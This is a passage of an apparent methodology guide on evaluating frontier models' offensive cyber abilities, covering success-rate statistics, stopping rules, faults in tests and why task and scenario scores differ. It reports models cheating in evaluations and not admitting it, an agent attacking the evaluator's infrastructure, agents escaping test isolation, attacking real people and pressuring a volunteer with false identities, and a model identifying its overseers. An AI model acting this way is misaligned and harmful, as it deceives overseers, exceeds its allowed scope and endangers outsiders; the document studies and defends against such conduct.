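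When every attempt succeeds, the upper end is 100% and the lower end is easy to calculate. The chance of 12 successes in a row is p^12, which equals 2.5% when p is about 74%. The same method gives these intervals for the other results:

| Range and model | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: GPT-5.5, April | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| The Last Ones: Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
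| The Last Ones: Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Cooling Tower: Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy: GPT-6 Astra, December | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy: GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

These samples are too small to show that the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview was better at The Last Ones. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as 3 against 6 about 37% of the time. The change in GPT-5.5's result from 2 to 3 successes is even weaker evidence of improvement. AISI does have other evidence that the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint was stronger, including its completion of Cooling Tower.

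An evaluator would need about 40 attempts with each model to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%. At $85 per run, that would cost about $3,400 for each model. Evaluators can sometimes detect a difference with fewer runs by comparing the average number of steps.

A few runs are enough to show a difference between models when it is very large. If GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra were equally good at Zero Energy, the chance that Sol would have all three failures in their 15 combined runs would be 1 in 455, even if Sol had made only three attempts. The results therefore show a real difference between the two models on this range. They don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds more often than GPT-6 Astra, since both succeeded every time, but GPT-6.2 Astra was better on speed and cost by a factor of more than 2.5.

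Succeeding in all 12 runs also does not show that a model almost never fails. A model with an 80% success rate would do so about 7% of the time. Using the same kind of interval, an evaluator would need about 72 successes in a row to be confident that the rate is at least 95%.

The intervals cover only random variation between repeated runs on the same range, not differences between networks. All twelve runs on Zero Energy used one network, and a thousand more would provide little evidence of how the model would do on another. AISI would have to build more ranges to learn that.

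### Work out the chance of success over several attempts

Someone who can try an attack repeatedly may care more about succeeding once than about the average success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Mythos Preview's first result on The Last Ones was 30%, with an interval from 7% to 65%. The formula gives very different answers across that interval:

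| Attempts | If p is 7% | If p is 30% | If p is 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 30% | 65% |
| 3 | 20% | 66% | 96% |
| 5 | 30% | 83% | 99% |
| 10 | 52% | 97% | Almost 100% |

An operator who wanted a 95% chance of at least one success would need 9 attempts if p is 30%, 42 if it is 7% and 3 if it is 65%. An evaluator who uses the formula to forecast what an attacker could achieve should apply it to the whole interval, not only the middle value.

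The formula works for repeated attempts at one scenario, but not for an average over different tasks. Suppose a model always solves half of the tasks in a suite and never solves the others. Its average success rate is 50%, so the formula would predict that it solves 97% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but it would still solve only half. Evaluators should calculate the at-least-once rate for each task or scenario and then average the results.

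The attempts must also be independent, which is a reasonable assumption in a range that the evaluator resets after every run, but less reasonable against a real defender.

Repeated attempts cannot always replace a larger budget per attempt. An evaluator with 100 million tokens could use them on one long run or ten runs of 10 million. On The Last Ones, where no model has finished with a budget below 30 million, the ten short runs would probably produce no completions. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found a similar pattern in tests outside cybersecurity. Spreading the same budget over several attempts helped most when the model only had to answer a question, and least when it had to work in an environment that changed with its actions.

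### Choose a stopping rule and report it

The rule for ending a series of attempts can bias the result. An evaluator might stop at the first success, or after ten attempts without one, and report successes divided by attempts. If the model's true success rate is 10%, the reported rate will average about 24%, because an early success ends the series before more failures can lower the rate. Stopping after a few failures can make an evaluator miss an ability the model has. A model with a 10% success rate fails its first five attempts 59% of the time.

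The simplest solution is to fix the number of attempts in advance. This can waste money on results that are already clear, so AISI has developed optstop, a tool that can end a test early. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, it does so when the range of plausible values for the success rate is narrow enough or has stopped changing. On public benchmarks of mathematics, science and writing, it cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97% without noticeably changing the estimated scores.

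The savings would probably be smaller on a cyber range, where ten attempts still leave a wide interval. Stopping early is also riskiest when success is rare, because a single success may be what the evaluator is looking for. The tool therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

Evaluators should also report the runs they exclude. AISI excluded the GPT-6 Astra run that the infrastructure problem interrupted, which is fair because the problem had nothing to do with the model. Counting that run as a failure would give 11 successes in 12 runs and reduce the lower end of the interval from 72% to 62%. This would hardly change the conclusion, but a few unexplained exclusions from a sample this small could change it a great deal.

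A reader needs the following information to interpret a result from a scenario:

| What to report | Example from AISI's tests |
|---|---|
| Model, checkpoint and date | The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones 3 and 6 times in 10 |
| Token budget and what it counts | 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones, including everything the model reads |
| Scaffold, including compaction and feedback | The model learned whether it had finished, but not how far it had got |
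| Safeguards and internet access | Both were off for Zero Energy |
| Starting position | The router fault put the models further inside Zero Energy than intended |
| Attempts, exclusions and stopping rule | 12 runs of Zero Energy with GPT-6 Astra, one of them interrupted |

Evaluators should also say whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens in AISI's April test, so its 30% success rate was an estimate of what it could do with that budget. With more tokens, some of the seven failed runs might have succeeded.

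## Check that a success was a real success

Twelve successes in twelve runs prove little if the model got the answer in a way the test was not meant to allow. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats a completed task as a lower bound on what a system can do, but that holds only if the model did the work. Evaluators need to look for false successes, where the model passed without showing the ability being tested, and for false failures, where it failed for some reason other than a lack of ability.

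### The faults and their signs

| Fault | Effect | Typical sign | Where it is likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was in the training data | False success | The model gives the right answer after very little investigation | Isolated tasks |
| The model took a prohibited shortcut | False success | Nothing the model did within the rules could have revealed the flag | Either |
| The environment was easier than intended | False success | Several runs skip the same obstacle | Scenarios |
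| The task had no solution | False failure | Every model stops at the same point, and so does the designers' own solution | Scenarios |
| The tools broke | False failure | The same errors recur whatever the model tries | Scenarios |
| The model refused, or a safeguard blocked it | False failure | The run ends in a refusal or an empty reply | Scenarios |
| The budget ran out | False failure | The model was still making progress when the run ended | Scenarios |

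Contamination mostly affects isolated tasks because many of them, including those in Cybench, come from competitions with published solutions. One remembered trick may also solve the whole task, whereas a model that remembers one step of The Last Ones still has 31 to complete. Even if the flag changes for every run, a model can still reuse a method it remembers. A better check is to alter the task so that the published method fails but the difficulty stays about the same. If the score then drops sharply, the model was probably relying on memory.

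Most of the other faults are more likely in scenarios because a long run has more places to go wrong. If each step had a 1% chance of a broken tool or a refusal that ends the run, this would spoil 1% of attempts at a one-step task but about 28% of attempts at a 32-step scenario. A network also has more settings to get wrong than a single server, as the router fault in Zero Energy showed. And the people who competed on a public CTF challenge have probably noticed if it is broken.

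A model can take shortcuts in either kind of test. A scenario gives it more opportunities to do so, but an evaluator who checks milestones can see that steps are missing. In an isolated task, the evaluator usually checks only the flag.

Four checks catch most of these faults:

1. Run the designers' own solution before the first attempt and after the last, with the same tools and network settings as the model. A range with no prepared route has no such solution, so its designers can only check that the individual parts work.
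2. For every success, trace the flag back through the transcript, the record of the model's reasoning and actions, to the step that revealed it.
3. Read the end of every failed run to see whether the model ran out of ideas, tokens or working tools.
4. Compare runs with one another. A step that every model skips, or that none can pass, deserves a closer look.

Reading transcripts is an established practice. When the US and UK institutes tested OpenAI's o1, the evaluation included a transcript review, and the US part used Cybench (NIST, 2024). But a single run can now use 100 million tokens, far more than a person can read, so evaluators use software to find the passages that matter. AISI has released one such tool, Transect, which also helps evaluators check their interpretation against the original transcript.

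### AISI's analysis of prohibited shortcuts

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) examined how often models try to break the rules of its cyber tests. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is out of scope or explicitly forbidden, and the model takes it to reach the goal by a route the task should not permit. The term doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

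The tests asked models to find a hidden flag, and nobody prompted them to cheat. Another language model then reviewed each transcript and labelled both individual actions and whole runs. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and used examples that people had identified to estimate how many cases it missed. Because it still misses some, AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the figures:

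| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are rates of attempts, so they don't mean that 14% of GPT-5.4's successes were false. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and to the best of its knowledge, none of the reported successes came from cheating. The differences between the OpenAI models are too small to rank them. If the 475 runs were independent, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 would be about 11–18%, which includes the rates for the other two.

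Common forms of cheating included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than less capable ones. AISI concludes that cheating depends heavily on the details of a model's training, not only on its ability.

Asking the model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Models did not consistently admit to trying to cheat, and they described the attempt as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, which is easy to do in a test that asks them to break into systems. Evaluators can reduce misunderstandings by stating which systems and sources are off limits.

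Reading the model's written reasoning is not enough either, and the evaluator also has to check what the model did. Models often took a prohibited action without discussing it, and Opus 4.7, which varies how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any about the prohibited action. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

### Decide how to count the affected runs

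After evaluators find the affected runs, they have to decide what to do with them. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at isolated tasks. It succeeds within the rules 45 times, fails 40 times and gets the flag by a prohibited shortcut 15 times. In 10 attempts at a scenario, the corresponding numbers are 4, 3 and 3.

| Treatment of shortcut runs | Isolated tasks | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 60 of 100 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
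| Discard | 45 of 85 (53%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Count as failures | 45 of 100 (45%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

The model scores higher on the isolated tasks than on the full scenarios if the shortcut runs count as failures, but lower if they count as successes, so readers could draw opposite conclusions from the same runs.

Discarding the runs assumes that the model would otherwise have succeeded in them as often as it did in the rest. If it took shortcuts mainly when it was stuck, 53% is too high. If it took them because they were quicker, it might have solved some of those tasks properly, which would make 45% too low. Counting the runs first as failures and then as successes gives the lowest and highest rates the model could have achieved in these 100 runs without shortcuts. An evaluator should publish both figures, then close the shortcut and repeat the affected runs.

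If a model tries a shortcut, gains nothing from it and then solves the task as intended, the success is real. The evaluator should count it and report the attempted shortcut separately.

False failures need different treatment. Attempts at tasks that turn out to be impossible should be discarded, because no model could have succeeded. If a model succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts, and 20 of the failures were at impossible tasks, discarding those 20 raises its score from 40% to 50%. A run that used up its budget should stay in as a failure, since the budget is one of the published test conditions. How to count refusals depends on the claim being made. They count as failures if the question is what the public could do with the released model, but an evaluator who wants to know the model's underlying ability should repeat the run with the safeguards off.

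### AISI's incident of July 2026

An impossible task can lower a model's score and also lead it to act outside the test environment. In the cheating analysis, AISI describes a challenge it had accidentally made unsolvable. The model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt failed, but AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

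A more serious case followed within days. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs by seven models, made to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
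|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although it says several cases came close to causing harm.

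The activity began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. It had no monitoring designed for the evaluation itself. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, as saying that detection after the fact "will not be enough".

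AISI gives several reasons for the behaviour. The range was hard, and in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. Agents also went out of scope in some runs with correct instructions, so the error doesn't explain every case. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone because it assumed that models with safety training did not need that instruction.

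Later tests suggest that such an instruction might not have been enough. In October, AISI replayed parts of the incident and edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), the edit did not reduce how often the model attacked. The model often agreed that the attack would be harmful but continued anyway.

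Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. This is good evidence that the models differ in that situation. The 83% figure doesn't show how often Mythos 5 would start an attack in an ordinary test, because Anthropic chose a starting point from a run that had already gone wrong.

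The incident also affects how to read the scores, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. Resetting the range after each attempt does not remove what an agent has left on the internet. A later run could succeed partly because of an earlier agent's work, and a confidence interval that assumes independent runs would be too narrow.

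### Mistakes about what is inside the test

AISI had meant to allow internet access. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026) describes a separate case at Irregular, where a configuration error gave the models internet access even though their instructions had stated they had none. GPT-5.6 Sol then broke into a real website that, according to OpenAI, it believed was part of the simulation.

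Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cyber evaluation runs and found three cases where models reached real systems from an outside firm's test environment. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes one case in which the model solved a capture-the-flag challenge with an attack that spread to real machines. A program that checked only the flag would have recorded an ordinary success on an isolated task.

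Three runs in 141,000 would hardly change an average score, but they could determine whether a model has ever solved a particular task. SC Media recommends that evaluators record the configuration of every test. If someone discovers a fault months later, the evaluator can work out which results it affected.

### Balance realism against containment

Real attackers can download tools, read documentation and look up known flaws. AISI allowed internet access so that its agents could do the same. Testing offline protects outsiders and stops models from searching for published solutions, but a model may then fail only because it lacks a resource that any attacker would have.

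After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that AISI had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. It could then resume most of its testing. Internet access is no longer the default, and evaluators must justify it. AISI is also adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

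Anthropic set stricter rules for the outside firms that test its models. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, they must use hardened environments without internet access and monitor tests continuously. They must also have the model search the environment for weaknesses under close supervision before the test begins, and confirm whether any tasks are impossible.

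OpenAI also now trains its frontier models without live internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company regularly has its strongest models try to escape the isolated system. OpenAI no longer relies on isolation alone, because its agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

A compromise is to allow only approved connections. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes US government guidance from October 2026 that recommends a strict list of permitted destinations and a monitored gateway. The agencies also suggest planting markers outside the permitted area. If an agent reaches one, evaluators know that containment has failed. An evaluator could put common security tools and documentation on the list and leave out sites where people publish solutions or where an agent could contact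 strangers. The agent would still lack some resources available to an attacker, such as a little-known tool that nobody thought to approve.

Evaluators can also simulate the parts of the internet that are too dangerous to include. AISI did this in September to study unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers, and found that GPT-6 Astra carried them out more often than earlier OpenAI models did. But such simulations are hard to make convincing. In an AISI experiment published in April, an agent inside an isolated environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of the people running it, despite AISI's initial precautions.

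## Explain a high task score beside a low scenario score

In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 of Irregular's medium and hard isolated tasks at least once. Irregular reports that the model's average success rate was 98% on network attack simulation, 91% on vulnerability research and exploitation, and 56% on evasion. On CyScenarioBench, the model solved 7 of 11 scenarios at least once, and 28% of its attempts succeeded.

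When a model scores high on isolated tasks but low on full attack scenarios, the obvious explanation is that it struggles to link steps together. The gap can also come from the choice of statistic, a skill that only the scenarios require, or a budget too small for a long operation. The cause matters because an attacker can easily increase the budget but may be unable to supply a missing skill.

### How the statistic changes the gap

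| Statistic | Isolated tasks | Scenarios | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once | 22 of 22 (100%) | 7 of 11 (64%) | 36 points |
| Average success rate | 98%, 91% and 56%, by type of task | 28% | 70, 63 and 28 points |

The gap calculated from the same results can therefore be anywhere from 28 to 70 percentage points. Subtracting the 28% in the second row from the 100% in the first would give 72 points, but would mix two different statistics. Comparing Sol's 28% with GPT-5.5's 14 of 15 scenarios on OpenAI's range would be a similar mistake, because OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if any of 16 trials succeeded.

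The at-least-once rate also depends on the number of attempts, which Irregular does not report.

The 28% average depends on both how many scenarios Sol solved at least once and how reliably it solved them. Sol never solved four of the 11 scenarios. If Irregular made the same number of attempts at every scenario, Sol's success rate on the other seven was 28% × 11/7, or about 44%. This is well below its results on two of the three types of isolated task, but not far below its 56% on evasion.

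GPT-5.5 shows a similar pattern. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved every isolated task, and solved more scenarios than GPT-5.4 at a lower cost per success. Irregular still saw operational security as an obstacle to using these abilities in real attacks. Sol's averages were within two points of GPT-5.5's on all three types of isolated task, but Sol solved a scenario that GPT-5.5 had not. This is weak evidence that Sol is the better model, since it concerns only one scenario.

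### The arithmetic of chained steps

High task scores and a low scenario score can both follow from the same level of skill. Suppose that a scenario has n steps, that the model passes each with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that a single failure ends the run. The chance of finishing is then p^n:

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 3% |
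| 95% | 60% | 19% |
| 97.9% | 81% | 50% |
| 99% | 90% | 72% |

A model that passes 95% of steps would finish a 32-step scenario, the length of AISI's range The Last Ones, only 19% of the time. To finish half the time, it would need to pass 97.9% of steps (0.5^(1/32)).

A model that can recover from mistakes is much more likely to finish the scenario. If it can retry each failed step once, and the retry is independent of the first attempt, it fails a step only when both attempts fail. The chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, so its chance of completing all 32 steps rises from 19% to 92%. This assumes that the 95% success rate per step doesn't already include retries. It may include some, because a model can usually try several approaches to an isolated task before its budget runs out.

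### Where the chain model fails

Real steps are not equally hard, and AISI's April results for The Last Ones allow a rough check of this. Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs. If all steps were equally hard, that would imply a success rate of 96.3% per step, and its failed runs would have averaged about 12 steps. They averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which under the same assumption would mean finishing about 22% of its runs. It finished none of its ten, which would happen only about 9% of the time. Both results suggest that the later steps are harder, although some runs may have stopped because they reached the token cap.

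Errors can also be correlated. Suppose a model passes 99% of steps in the half of its runs where it interprets the network correctly, and 91% in the rest. The average is still 95%, but the chance of finishing all 32 steps is 39% instead of 19%, because the failures are concentrated in the bad runs.

Correlation also makes retries less useful. If half of a model's failures come from misunderstandings it would repeat on every try, unlimited retries could raise a 95% success rate per step only to 97.5%. The chance of finishing all 32 steps would be at most 44%. If the model can't pass one essential step, it will never finish, however many retries it gets and however good it is at the other 31.

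Many scenarios also have several routes to the goal. Two independent routes with a 19% chance each would give a 35% chance of success, but only if the model notices that the first has failed and has enough tokens left to try the second.

Evaluators cannot distinguish between these cases from a completion rate alone. A model would finish 19% of its runs if it passed each of 32 steps 95% of the time, or if it always passed 31 steps and passed the remaining one 19% of the time. Evaluators should therefore publish where each run stopped, since failures would be spread along the chain in the first case and would all occur at the same step in the second.

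### Test one possible cause at a time

Evaluators can test most explanations by changing one condition and rerunning the scenario:

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning, tracking or recovery | Start the model just before the step it failed, with a clean record and everything it needs | It passes the step |
| A missing skill | Make the same change | It still fails the step |
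| Working at too low a level | Let the model request whole operations that reliable programs carry out | It completes more scenarios |
| Trouble finding the target | Tell the model where the weakness is | It exploits the weakness |
| Too small a budget | Let stopped runs continue with more tokens | More of them finish |

These tests don't perfectly separate the possible causes. A hint about a weakness's location also saves tokens, for example, so it could help a model whose main problem was its token budget. Published studies have tried some of these changes, but usually on different networks and with different models.

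### Planning, tracking and recovery

In late 2025, Irregular attributed the gap mainly to three weaknesses. Models had trouble keeping to one strategy over thousands of interactions, tracking the state of the network and their own earlier actions, and changing course after a technical failure or a dead end. They could often write correct commands, read logs and suggest what to probe next on a particular service, but they were poor at working out which condition to test next.

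Irregular supported this diagnosis with its experience of testing models but published no scenario scores alongside it. It also said that models could not yet run whole intrusions partly because they still lacked some of the individual skills.

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) offers more direct evidence by comparing logs of what models did in simulated networks with reference solutions for the same networks. For the best existing system tested, 47% to 90% of actions were irrelevant to the attack, depending on the model and network. The models tried to guess passwords or attacked services that had no usable flaw. Another system, PentestGPT, often tried to cover its tracks by deleting the command history on the attacker's own machine.

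Models might also lose track because the record of their work grows long. In one logged run, Claude Sonnet 4 issued 108 commands and built up a record of about 54,000 tokens. A single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths. Singer and colleagues think records like this probably make it harder to keep to a plan, but they didn't test this by shortening the record and changing nothing else.

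By mid-2026, Sol had solved 7 of Irregular's 11 scenarios, so planning was no longer an obstacle in all of them. Irregular still listed orchestration, operational security and making quick decisions among Sol's weaknesses. An isolated task may not test quick decisions at all if nothing in its environment changes while the model thinks.

### The level at which the model acts

Incalmo tests a different explanation, that models fail because they have to both plan an operation and write every command themselves. Singer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built a system that separates the two jobs. The language model chooses among five kinds of task, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and ordinary programs carry out the task, using a library of known exploits where necessary. The system also keeps a database of what the model has found, suggests possible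 routes and maintains connections to compromised machines.

The researchers tested it on MHBench, a set of 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. In 10 networks the goal was to copy out important files, and in the other 30 it was to gain full control of important machines. Each system had five attempts per network, of up to 75 minutes each. A system succeeded on a network if it reached at least one target in any of the five attempts.

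With a normal command line and a prompt written with expert help, Sonnet 4 succeeded in 3 of the 40 networks. With Incalmo, it succeeded in 37. In 28 of those, it succeeded in all five attempts, so the generous definition of success doesn't explain the improvement. But reaching every target was much harder than reaching one. Even with all five attempts combined, the model with Incalmo reached every target in only 9 networks.

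This is strong evidence that the system around a model can greatly change its scenario score. It doesn't show that planning at a higher level was the only thing that mattered, because Incalmo also gave the model reliable tools and a better memory. Singer and colleagues therefore removed or replaced some of its parts and tested the altered versions on smaller sets of networks:

| Version of Incalmo | Result |
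|---|---|
| Small predefined actions instead of the five high-level tasks | No success in any of 10 networks, with any of 10 models |
| No access for the planning model to the database or suggested routes | Success in 1–5 fewer of the 10 networks than with the full system, depending on the model |
| Language models instead of ordinary programs for all five tasks | No success in any of 3 networks |

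In the first version, the models apparently couldn't combine the small actions into a successful attack. They had ready-made exploits, so being unable to write exploits doesn't fully explain their failure. In the last version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could plan at the higher level but failed when it also had to carry out all the tasks. It could succeed in all three networks when it handled only one task, such as moving between machines, and ordinary programs did the rest. Each language model carrying out a task was limited to ten interactions, which may have lowered the results.

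Incalmo therefore helped with both planning and execution. A model that did poorly with the command line but well with Incalmo may have lacked some of the skills it needed, rather than merely using them at the wrong level. That may matter little to an attacker if ordinary software can supply the missing skills.

The choice of model mattered less than one might expect. Ten models, including small ones such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, each succeeded with Incalmo in 6 to 9 of 10 networks. But some planning errors remained. The three networks that Incalmo never solved had to be scanned from both outside and inside, and the models did not seem to account for the possibility that the two scans could give different results.

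All of these results come from models released by mid-2025, tested in networks with already known flaws and no defenders. Singer and colleagues could not test GPT-5 because OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from carrying out the attacks, so a low score would have reflected refusal rather than inability.

### Finding the target

An isolated task usually points the model at one vulnerable program. In a scenario, the model may first have to find which of many machines or web pages has a weakness. *AgentCyberRange* measures how much this search matters by giving models different amounts of information about the same targets.

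The benchmark has two parts. One asks models to find and exploit 110 flaws in 15 web applications. In the other, the model begins with an entry point to one of eight networks, which have 156 internal machines in total, and tries to take over as much of the network as possible. Each part has three levels of help:

| Level | Web applications | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The application's address | The address of the entry point |
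| 1 | Also which pages have flaws | Also a map of the network |
| 2 | Also the type of each flaw | Also specific flaws and hints, such as where to find leaked credentials |

GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, had the best results of the six systems tested. Its average success rate over three attempts rose with the most help:

| Part | Level 0 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 16.1% | 33.0% |
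| Networks | 31.7% | 46.3% |

In the web applications, most systems improved much more when told which pages had flaws than when also told the type of flaw. The first hint raised success rates by up to 21.8 percentage points. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws that took two interactions to reach, such as logging in and opening a menu, but only 11% of those that took six. On average, each extra interaction reduced the detection rate by about a quarter.

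This is good evidence that finding the target was a major obstacle in web applications. It wasn't the only one, since GPT-5.5 still failed to exploit two thirds of the flaws once it had their locations and types.

The results for the networks are less clear. Several systems gained little from a map, because they still had to work out which machines to attack and how to reach them. The specific hints in level 2 helped more, but this may be partly because they helped models recall published exploits.

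One failure shows why a map might not be enough. The intended attack began with a company wiki, where the attacker could find credentials for a server that stored source code. The attacker could then read that code to find a flaw in another application. Models broke into the wiki but didn't recognise what it was useful for. They did not search it systematically for credentials, so they never reached the later stages.

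PentestGPT-V2, a specialised hacking agent, also failed on cases like this. This is consistent with the results from Incalmo because the two systems faced different problems. Incalmo could look up exploits for the known flaws in its networks, whereas the wiki attack required the model to recognise useful information and find a new flaw. PentestGPT-V2 was also tested only on cases that every other system had failed, so the result doesn't show that specialised agents are no help in general.

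### A missing skill

A model can solve every isolated task and still lack a skill that the scenarios require. Irregular's isolated tasks cover network attacks, vulnerability research and evasion, but CyScenarioBench also requires models to manipulate simulated employees, which the isolated tasks don't test.

Sol's weakness at evasion could also explain much of its low scenario average. If a scenario had two steps that required evasion, and Sol passed each 56% of the time, it would finish 31% of its runs even if it never failed at anything else, close to its average of 28%. But 25 steps, each with a 95% success rate, would also give 28%, so the average cannot show whether Sol has one weak skill or makes occasional mistakes at everything. Irregular could help settle this by publishing the success rate for each capability within its scenarios.

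*AgentCyberRange* offers some evidence about how well models evade defences across whole networks. When antivirus software deleted a model's malicious file, the model could often alter the file and regain access. But models repeatedly attacked honeypots, which are decoy systems meant to expose intruders, and left warnings in the logs. They could get past an automatic defence but were bad at staying unnoticed, so an isolated evasion task that tests only one of these abilities would be a poor guide to the other.

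### Too small a budget

A budget that is generous for an isolated task may be small for a scenario. In its April tests, AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens for an expert-level task and 100 million for The Last Ones. AISI estimates that the range would take an expert about 20 hours, so the model had about 5 million tokens per hour of expert work. On a four-hour task, it would have had 12.5 million per hour. AISI has found that agents score higher with larger token caps, so this difference may explain part of the gap between the two scores.

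Time limits can have the same effect. *AgentCyberRange* allowed two hours per network, and runs with GLM-5.1 lasted 111 minutes on average. Many must have reached the limit or come close to it. Runs with GPT-5.5 averaged 85 minutes, so the limit probably affected them less.

But a larger budget doesn't close the gap for every model. Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, even with the same 100 million tokens per run as Mythos Preview.

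### When the comparison itself creates the gap

Some gaps between task and scenario scores have little to do with linking steps together. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) reports that models scored around 70% or more on tests of security knowledge but had only 20–40% success in scenarios where they had to attack and defend at the same time. The researchers see this as a gap between knowing about security and being able to act on it.

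However, the higher figure comes mainly from multiple-choice questions, and the lower one is the share of matches that a model won. In each match, two teams of agents defended identical systems and attacked each other's for 20 minutes. GPT-5 won 40% of its matches, drew 40% and lost 20%. At most one side can win each match, and a model's share of wins depends on its opponents, so the shares might not change even if every model became twice as good at hacking.

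CAIBench also includes isolated CTF challenges and cyber ranges, which make for a more relevant comparison:

| Model | Basic CTF challenges | Cybench | Cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 46% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 28% | 60% |
| alias1 | 67% | 31% | 50% |
| alias0 | 67% | 14% | 30% |

All four models did better on the ranges than on Cybench, and three of the four did worse on the ranges than on the basic challenges. An evaluator could claim a gap in either direction, depending on which set of isolated tasks they compared with the ranges.

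The 2025 results do not show that long operations were easier for models than isolated tasks, because the models used a different agent and had a larger budget on the ranges. Many of the ranges came from public collections of practice machines, so the models may have been exposed to solutions, and some mainly required routine methods such as guessing passwords. With only ten ranges, each one changes the score by 10 percentage points. The comparison between models needs extra caution because Sanz-Gómez and colleagues work for Alias Robotics, the company that makes alias1 and alias0.

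*AgentCyberRange* reports a similar reversal. Without hints, GPT-5.5 scored 16.1% on single web applications but 31.7% on networks of many machines. The web tests asked the model to find every listed flaw in an application, about seven on average, within 150 steps. A test can therefore be hard because it requires a thorough search, even without a long chain of attacks.

If a gap between the task and scenario scores is to be evidence about chaining, the isolated tasks should match the scenario's steps as closely as possible. An evaluator could split a scenario into its steps, prepare a clean starting state for each, and test the same model on each step separately with the same tools. Multiplying the success rates would give the expected completion rate if linking the steps added no difficulty. A much lower rate in the full scenario would then point to problems with planning, memory or the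 budget.

### When scenarios separate models that tasks do not

Models with nearly the same score on isolated tasks can also score very differently on full scenarios. If one model passes 95% of steps and another passes 98%, the first would finish 19% of its runs through a scenario with 32 independent steps, and the second would finish 52%.

AISI's results from spring 2026 show some of this effect. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that all current frontier models had been able to solve the basic isolated tasks since at least February. GPT-5.5 also solved 99% of practitioner-level tasks. These tasks could no longer distinguish the best models, yet no model had completed The Last Ones before April.

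The expert-level tasks were still hard enough to be informative. Digital Watch gives the same four scores as The Decoder:

| Model | Expert-level tasks | Completed The Last Ones | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 runs | About 22 |
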